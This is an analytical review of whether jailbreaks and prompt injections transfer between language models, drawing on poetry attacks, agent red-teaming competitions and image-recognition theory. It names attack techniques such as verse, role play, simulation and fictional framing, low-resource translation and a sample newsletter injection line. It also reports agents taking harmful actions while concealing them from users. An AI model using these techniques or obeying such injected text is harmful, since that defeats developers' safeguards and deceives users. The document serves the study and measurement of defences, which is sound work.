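# Do natural-language attacks exploit features that all language models share?

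## What is a transferable natural-language attack?

A transferable natural-language attack is ordinary, readable text that gets an AI language model to break its developer's rules and also works on another developer's model. The text may give the model a role to play, tell a story, take the form of a poem or put a question in the past tense. Companies train their models separately and keep most of the details private, so it is not obvious why the same few sentences should work on several of them. One proposed explanation comes from image recognition, where researchers traced a similar pattern to fragile regularities in the training images that many models learn. Competing explanations involve the models' inner workings, the text they learned from, or the way companies teach them to refuse.

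### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. To calculate the probabilities, it passes the sequence through many layers of simple calculating units. Each layer encodes the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a representation.

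Training has two main stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in pretraining developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of this data comes from the public internet. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text and has no settled habit of refusing. A pretraining run is this whole process carried out once, from one random starting point.

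Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. Safety tuning, the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) attributes one class of attacks to that mismatch, because a model can follow some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Some developers also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another and is one way that two companies' models can end up with the same habits.

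The public uses a larger system built around the model, often with a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. An attack on this system has to get past both the filter and the model. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that filters can also be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect.

Outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are trained, so researchers usually cannot look up whether two commercial models learned from the same text or went through similar safety tuning. They have to infer it or work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

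### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and three kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safety tuning trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user, and hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a newsletter might contain a line telling any email assistant to describe it as the best newsletter of the year. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to a basic property of language models, which receive both instructions and data as text through a single channel.

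Attacks also differ in what they look like. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain conjuring tricks.

- A natural-language attack is one that a person can read as meaningful text. Here the user might ask for a short story in which a retired magician teaches an apprentice to make a coin vanish.
- An adversarial suffix is a string that an automatic search has found and that the attacker adds to the request. The user asks plainly for the secret of the coin trick, then pastes in a run of word fragments and stray punctuation that means nothing to a human reader.
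- An encoding disguises the request itself, for example by putting the question about the coin into Morse code.

Some attacks are hard to classify. NIST groups translation into a less common language with ciphers, reasoning that both take a request outside the text that safety tuning covered, but a speaker of the language can read the translation. Software can also write readable attacks, so "natural-language" describes the text, regardless of who or what wrote it.

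The distinction matters because a search program fits a suffix to the quirks of one model, so it is surprising when the suffix works on others. A story about a magician isn't tailored to any particular model. Anwar and colleagues say that transfer comes "for free" for attacks like the story, and that it is less expected for attacks found by automatic search, although researchers observe it widely. In 2024 they listed why attacks transfer as an open research question.

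### Transfer, universality and success rates

An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes transfer in terms of an original model, a new model, and a criterion fixed in advance for what counts as a jailbreak, such as a safety classifier or a human annotator. The prompt transfers if the new model's answer also meets the criterion. Transfer is separate from universality. An attack is universal if it works for many requests, even if it fails on every other model. The magician's story, for example, would be universal if it also got the model to explain card tricks and the rabbit in the hat.

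The usual measure of either is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a word-matching script or another language model) counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies often report instead the share of *requests* for which at least one attempt succeeded. This figure is more generous because it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The paper describes a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. With 392 attempts, a request that gets through 1% of the time will get through at least once with probability 98%.

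Repeating a harmful request unchanged can get a model to comply, which can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. For half of the requests, a judge that assessed content counted at least one of the 100 answers as a success. A transfer study that allows many tries on the second model partly measures this effect, so it needs to report how often that model complies with the same request without the attack.

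### Why the judge matters

Early studies counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how far this can mislead. They paid people to rate 1,361 answers for how much harmful help they gave, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared automatic judges with those ratings. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores each answer by a simple formula:

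score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but has no substance. This judge scored answers 0.01 too high.

The gap was so wide because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that refuses almost nothing because its makers trained the safety tuning out of it. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the jailbreaks.

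Confusing prompts can badly distort measurements of transfer, because they may confuse every model in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and tried them on three open-weight models. Judged by phrase matching, the attack succeeded on 92%, 100% and 96% of requests on the three models, which suggests almost perfect transfer. When a language model judged the same answers by StrongREJECT's criteria, the rates were 2%, 6% and 0%. Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, that a scoring program had rated most harmful, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

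Judges can also undercount successes. In the same study, a classifier found no successes for an attack that uses a science-fiction frame, while the judge with StrongREJECT's criteria found 56 in 150. Without human labels we can't tell which was right, but a judge that misses harmful content inside a story would understate the success of the attacks discussed here. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six automatic judges against human labels. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of answers in the larger of two test sets, second to JADES, a newer judge, at 92.3%. Even JADES counted as successes 5.8% of the answers that people had marked as failures.

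Small errors of this kind do most harm when they differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognizes 76% of real successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, and the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is weaker.

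### How much overlap chance alone produces

Even with a perfect judge, two models can break on many of the same attacks without having anything in common. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 400 break model A and 500 break model B. If the two sets are unrelated, half of the 400 attacks that break A will also break B, so 200 attacks will break both. Someone who tried only those 400 attacks on B would report a transfer rate of 50%, which is the same as B's rate on all 1,000 attacks. If 300 attacks broke both models instead, the transfer rate would be 75%, and the extra 100 attacks would be evidence of something shared.

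The trap is worst with weak models, as the figures for three unrelated pairs show.

| Model A breaks on | Model B breaks on | Both break, by chance | Apparent transfer from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The first pair shares only a high failure rate, though it seems to share a flaw. For the last pair, an overlap of 5% would be striking, because it is five times what we would expect by chance.

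*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for ordinary test questions, where two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items. The paper starts from a measure called error consistency, which divides the agreement observed beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance. It is zero when two models agree no more often than unrelated models would. For models A and B above, chance predicts the same outcome, both breaking or both holding, on 50% of attacks. An overlap of 300 attacks raises that to 70%, so error consistency is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

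Two models may both break on more prompts than expected by chance because some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose half the prompts in a test each have an 80% chance of breaking any given model and the other half have a 20% chance, with each outcome independent. Each model breaks on 50% of prompts overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected overlap of 25%. The actual overlap is 34%. The excess shows that prompts differ in strength, which is worth explaining, but it does not show that these two models are any more alike than another pair.

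Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, address this by comparing vulnerability profiles. A model's vulnerability profile is its rate of non-refusal on each prompt in a fixed set, here 3,212 jailbreak prompts with 20 answers to each. On a subset of prompts that combine standard templates with standard requests, they estimate for each model how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, subtract both estimates, and compare what remains. The profiles measure willingness to answer, not the quality of the help, though they exclude incoherent answers.

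The right baseline can also come from repeating an experiment. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how strongly the failures of pairs of defences correlate across harmful behaviours. Two separate runs of the same attack with no defence in place correlated at 0.62. The fifteen pairs that did not involve a guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, which would suggest considerable shared weakness if there were no baseline, but ten of the fifteen fell below 0.62.

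### The explanations, and what would test them

Five explanations compete for whatever overlap is left after these corrections.

- Brittle features in the data: models pick up patterns that predict the right answer in training but that a small change to the input can reverse, and separately trained models pick up the same ones because the patterns lie in the data.
- Similar representations: different models come to arrange texts in much the same way internally, so an input that slips past one tends to slip past the next, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues.
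- Shared pretraining text: companies draw on much of the same internet, and their models inherit the same associations from it.
- Shared safety tuning: companies teach refusal with similar methods and examples, which leave similar gaps.
- Shared ability to understand the attack: any model good enough to follow a story or decode a cipher can act on the request inside, so the attack needs competence in its target and no common flaw.

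These explanations are compatible, since shared text could well be what makes representations similar, but they lead to different predictions. If pretraining text determines whether an attack transfers, two models that learned from the same text should be vulnerable to the same prompts even when their pretraining runs differed. If understanding determines it, a weaker model should sometimes be safe from an attack because it cannot understand the prompt.

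The claim that all models share the feature an attack exploits is too loose to test. A testable version would name a population, such as every major model on sale on a given date. Researchers would have to use the same attack on each model, with equal numbers of tries and a judge whose errors they have checked on each one. The overlap in the models' failures would have to exceed what failure rates and prompt strength predict. Researchers would also have to locate the feature in every model in the population and show that changing it stops the attack from working. A single model without the feature would refute the claim, and if the attack still worked on that model, the feature could not be the whole reason the attack works.

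## How often does an attack on one company's model work on another's?

Several studies since 2025 have tested part of that claim by sending the same attacks to major models from many companies. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same attack on two models from the same company.

### Twenty poems and 25 models

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent the same 20 short poems once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The poems were in English and Italian, and each expressed a harmful request through metaphor and ended with an instruction. The researchers did not adapt the poems to any model or send follow-up messages. They counted 62% of the answers as unsafe, using a majority vote of three language models and human checks on a sample.

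Twenty poems are a small sample, and because their authors picked them, they may overstate how well the attack works. A second experiment used 1,200 harmful requests from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each request as verse, using the same instruction every time. The 25 models gave unsafe answers to 8% of the requests in prose and 43% in verse.

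| Company | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, verse raised the rate of unsafe answers for every company, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still refused more than 90% of the time. Their description of poetic form as a "universal bypass" is therefore too strong. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). On the 20 hand-written poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all of them and GPT-5 nano to none.

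A model that usually resists automatically converted poems may still be vulnerable to hand-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 10% of the converted requests but 45% of the hand-written poems. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 9% and 50%. The two sets contain different requests, so the subject matter may explain part of the gap, but the hand-written poems may also have worked more often because they were better written.

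The judging also made it fairly easy for an attack to count as successful. An answer could be labeled unsafe for engaging willingly with a harmful request, even if it gave little usable detail. All three judges were themselves among the 25 models under test. The low prose baseline suggests that the judges rarely mislabeled ordinary answers as unsafe, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy on answers to poems, which may be vaguer or more figurative.

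Within some families, the smaller models were harder to break. The hand-written poems worked on 75% of tries against Google's smallest Gemini model in the study, 90% against the middle one and 100% against the largest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out the request behind the metaphor, which would fit the view that an attack depends on its target's ability to understand it. But the evidence is weak, because the three GPT-5 models differ by only one or two poems out of 20, and the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models broke more often than the larger. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its weakness than its size was, possibly because of safety tuning.

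### Two competitions to break AI agents

Attacks written as poems test whether a model will give out forbidden information. Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions, has tested agents (models that use tools to act for someone). Two of its competitions produced the largest collections of human-written attacks with results on transfer between models.

The first ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their instructions in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of violation. Some attackers addressed the agent directly, while others used indirect prompt injection.

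The organisers then selected up to five good attacks for each pair of model and target behaviour, and tried attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same company had similar weak points, and the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks made for almost any other model. Most attacks were closely tailored to one behaviour and one model, but a minority needed hardly any changes to work on others. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

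*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second competition. It allowed only indirect prompt injections, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models without knowing which model was which, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

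To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each model and behaviour, 2,679 in all, and re-ran them on the 13 models plus two more. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.
- Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%.
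- Attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

These rates should be compared with how often an attack works twice on the same model. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded. Even for the models with more repeatable results, the researchers reported only that the repeat rate was 50% or higher. An attack that transfers half the time may therefore work about as well on the new model as on the original.

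Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following" that many models share. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, is more cautious. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes shared weaknesses only as a potential explanation. Selection could produce much of the same pattern, because only about one attempt in 200 got past Claude Opus 4.5, and those that did were probably unusually strong. The transfer rates include no correction for attack strength like the one Chang and colleagues made.

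The averages are even harder to interpret. Over the whole set, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues caution that attacks found on weaker models dominate the set, so the averages mostly measure how well those attacks transfer. Each model's average also includes the attacks first found on that model. For Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% of 2,679 is about 67 successes. If at least half of the 44 attacks first found on that model worked again, they made up roughly a third or more of those successes, and attacks from other models succeeded less than 2.5% of the time.

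The researchers also searched for near-identical attacks by converting each successful one into a list of numbers and linking those with similar numbers. The largest cluster has 63 submissions, which together succeeded on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on 9 models. All of them present the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls. This is good evidence that one idea can work on many companies' models with small changes of wording, though a single participant wrote all 63. The cluster contains only successful attacks, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Participants could also reuse a trick on one model after another, adjusting it each time, which Dziemian and colleagues say may make attacks seem to transfer more than they do. By contrast, they published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model (one whose developer keeps its weights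 private).

### Which parts of an attack carry over

The competitions left open which parts of an attack make it succeed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) studied this by breaking known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Some are natural-language devices such as role play, stories, documents to complete and appeals to false authority. Others are encodings, or follow-up messages sent after the model's first answer. The team, mostly from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

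In July 2026 they tried all 1,500 combinations on the flagship models of four companies, using requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only for those that did well. The costs below, from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are their estimates of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

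| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's combinations must have transferred often between Grok and Gemini. The two totals add up to 616, but there were only 500 combinations, so at least 116 were universal jailbreaks on both models. But with failure rates this high, two unrelated models would have about 178 in common by chance, so we can't conclude from the totals alone that Grok and Gemini are especially alike. None of the hundreds of combinations that worked on Grok or Gemini was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

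Timm and colleagues also estimated how much each building block helped by comparing the success rates of combinations with and without it. They highlight three that consistently raised success across domains on both Grok and Gemini, and three that helped only in some cases. Some building blocks therefore transfer better than others. But the comparison covers only the two models on which the attacks succeeded, so a building block that seems broadly effective may still do nothing against a well-defended model.

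The building blocks are mostly adaptations of published jailbreaks, because companies tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues write that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism, adapted to a fresh construction". If so, a study that replays old prompts word for word will underestimate how widely the ideas behind them work. Timm and colleagues' own counts are probably low too. Checked against human labels, their judging system counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be more effective against strong models.

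In a September 2026 test, an independent researcher instead held the wording fixed, putting 179 harmful requests into one reusable template and sending them to 23 models from seven companies. An answer counted as a success only if StrongREJECT's judge gave it a perfect score. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests with the nine most vulnerable models. It never succeeded on three recent Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it succeeded every time on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate could also depend on whether a model reasoned at length before answering. With this reasoning, the rate fell from 99% to 24% on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but rose from 92% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

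### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures robustness by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one for every system they tested. Jailbreaking one model took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it. Jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

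Davies (2025), who works at the institute, also reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. The subject of the request mattered even more. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests for help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A transfer study that covers only biology could therefore reach a very different conclusion from one that covers fraud or harassment, even with the same models and attacks.

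UK AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for each system separately, and the seven-hour case needed its own. These jailbreaks did not have to work on more than one system, so they do not show whether the systems had the same weakness.

More capable models are not necessarily more robust. UK AISI found that scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). The data come from Gray Swan's first competition, so this finding is not independent of that competition's results. UK AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work companies put into their defences.

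### Results from autumn 2026

Two recent studies developed attacks on a small open-weight model and then tried them on larger commercial ones. One of them, *JailBound* (2026), published in November, used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Without further tuning, its attacks succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates on small open-weight models from Meta and Google were 41% and 44%. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a private copy of a free model and still have some success on other models, but the success rate drops by a large amount that depends on the target.

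*CoFiBreak* (October 2026) trained a program to attack a small Llama model over several turns of conversation, then replayed the conversations unchanged on newer models. On a standard set of harmful requests, a single try succeeded 13% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 11% on GPT-5 mini and 45% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ten tries per request, the figures rose to 53%, 35% and 90%. Fictional framing dominated the successful attacks on GPT-5 mini, while asking for instructions one step at a time was the most common successful strategy on the other two. If every model had the same single weakness, we would expect the same strategy to be the most common on all three.

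Repeated attempts also raised the success rate in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that more attempts help mainly where the defence is already weak.

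Rankings of models go out of date quickly, because a company's position can change with its next release. In August 2026 the security company F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has the newer Grok 4.7 in third place. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Attacks commonly transfer between companies, but no fixed set of attacks has worked on every major model.

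### The model and the filters around it

The strongest evidence against universal transfer comes from closed models, which outsiders usually test as complete products. Timm and colleagues tested every model through its company's own service, so a failed attack could mean that the model refused or that a filter blocked a request the model would have answered.

*Behold Mythos!* explains that prompts to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers, programs that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. The system may refuse a flagged request or pass it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The flagged subjects overlap heavily with those on the AI Security Leaderboard, so Fable's score of zero shows that the product resisted the attacks, but not whether the model inside it lacks the weakness that Grok and Gemini have.

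Whether an attack transfers can depend on a product's safeguards as well as its model. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after someone found a jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks. F5 reports that Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests. A transfer study could have recorded a success before the fix and a failure after it, even if the model's own response to the prompt had stayed the same. In principle, researchers could compare Fable 5 with Claude Mythos, which AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes as the version without safeguards, but only selected organisations can use Mythos.

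The September test of 23 models ran into the same difficulty with Meta. Meta's older open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, complied with nearly every request placed in the jailbreak template. With the newer Muse Spark 1.1, tested with reasoning switched on, Meta's service blocked all 179 requests, with or without the jailbreak, so outsiders can't tell from this what the model itself would have written.

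Filters can't explain all the resistance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, so people can run it without OpenAI's filters, yet it gave unsafe answers to only 9% of the requests that Bisconti and colleagues converted into verse. On the hand-written poems, it gave unsafe answers 50% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-5. That difference might reflect filters around GPT-5, better safety tuning, or both. To separate these, researchers need to run the same attacks on a model with its filters switched off, which researchers outside the companies can usually do only with open-weight models.

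## What is the non-robust features explanation in image recognition?

Image recognition researchers were puzzled by attacks that carry over from one model to another before anyone tried such attacks on chatbots. An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "ship". In the early 2010s researchers found that they could change the label by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. They call the altered image an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel affects the classifier's output, then adjusts the pixels slightly to make a wrong label more likely. The attacker repeats these steps, keeping the total change under a fixed limit.

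An adversarial example that fools one classifier often fools others, including ones with a different architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections). *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the image changes that fool a model span about 25 independent directions, and that these directions partly overlap between models. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also constructed universal attacks, which are single patterns that cause mistakes on many different images.

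Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial attacks exploit real regularities in images. These regularities help a classifier get the right answer, but people cannot see them. Most early explanations instead treated adversarial examples as accidents, caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. It is hard to see why such accidents would recur in separately trained models.

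### Useful features and brittle features

In this framework a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, for example a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose there are two classes, and the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E means the average over all images from the source of the data. A feature is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the rules permit an attacker to make to each image:

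E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

A small example shows why a classifier would rely on such features. Suppose it uses 101 measurements to tell apart two kinds of image, labelled +1 and −1. One strong measurement equals the label in 90% of images and its opposite in the rest. The other 100 are weak. Each equals 0.2 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 58% of the time. But the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds the 100 weak measurements together. Now suppose an attacker can change every measurement by up to 0.4.

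| | Agreement with label | Agreement after attack | Accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong measurement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |
| One weak measurement | 0.2 | −0.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Sum of the 100 weak measurements | 20 | −20 | 98% | 2% |

The best combination of all 101 measurements is right about 99% of the time on ordinary images but less than 10% of the time under attack. To resist the attack, the classifier would have to ignore the weak measurements and accept 90% accuracy. Ordinary training never teaches it to do this, because it rewards only accuracy on ordinary images. In adversarial training, the classifier learns to ignore the weak measurements because developers attack it throughout training and teach it the right answer for the attacked images.

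The example also shows how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer. A second classifier, trained on new images from the same source, would learn to use the same weak measurements, because they correlate with the label in the images themselves. The attacker's change would then fool the second classifier too.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If an attack changes features of the wrong class, a new classifier should be able to learn about that class from the faint pattern the attack adds. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction.

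1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the image's true label with the target class.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these altered images and labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary images with their true labels.

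To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with the wrong labels. The researchers made one version with random target classes and another in which each class's target was the next class on the list, so every dog had the label "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
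|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The results for the fixed rule are the most surprising, because the visible content of those images is misleading. The classifier learned to recognise real frogs from faint patterns added to pictures of dogs. If it had learned from shapes and colours instead, it would have called every dog a frog and got almost every test image wrong.

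The same CIFAR-10 classifier matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels. It had learned more from the added patterns than from what the pictures show. In a control, the researchers made the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, which relies less on brittle features. A new classifier trained on those images matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and only 5.8% of the true ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the approach to five collections of medical images and finds useful brittle features there too.

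Brittle features may not explain all of the accuracy in these experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. A robust feature such as "looks like a cat" starts out unrelated to the random label, but an attack that pushes an image towards "cat" can make it very slightly more cat-like, so the feature weakly predicts the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, but point to the fixed-rule version, where leakage can't raise accuracy because the robust features indicate the wrong class.

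Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the experiment is a form of distillation in which the new classifier imitates the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new classifier cannot be copying the old one's internal settings, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. If it copies the old one's features instead, it is doing what they hypothesized. Those features must also be useful on real images, or the new classifier would do badly on them.

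### Removing the brittle features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They modified each training image to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier, then used ordinary training to fit a new classifier to the modified images. The new classifier was right on 85.4% of clean images and 48.2% of images under a mild attack, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original images. Changing only the training data therefore made the classifier much more robust.

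This result has held up less well than the relabelling experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, retested it with a stronger attack. Accuracy under attack was 2.0% for a classifier trained on rewritten images and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rewritten images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap. Training data affects how vulnerable a classifier is, but rewriting the images this way does not replace adversarial training.

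### The link to transfer

To test whether shared features explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used type of classifier. They then measured how often attacks made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers with the same five architectures.

Architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images also misclassified more of the attack images. This fits the theory, because an architecture that readily picks up the ResNet-50's brittle features should both learn more from the mislabelled images and make more errors when an attacker changes those features. The pattern held when an attack counted as a success only if it produced the particular wrong label the attacker wanted.

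Still, the experiment shows a correlation between learning and transfer across five architectures, which doesn't establish that shared data causes transfer. An architecture that closely resembles the ResNet-50 might score highly on both measures because of its design.

### Attacks that exploit one model's flaws

Some adversarial examples don't exploit features that classifiers share. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made attacks designed to fool one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still chose the right label. The attacks fooled the target classifier 99.3% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained classifier, not used to make them, only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the new classifier 82.5% of the time.

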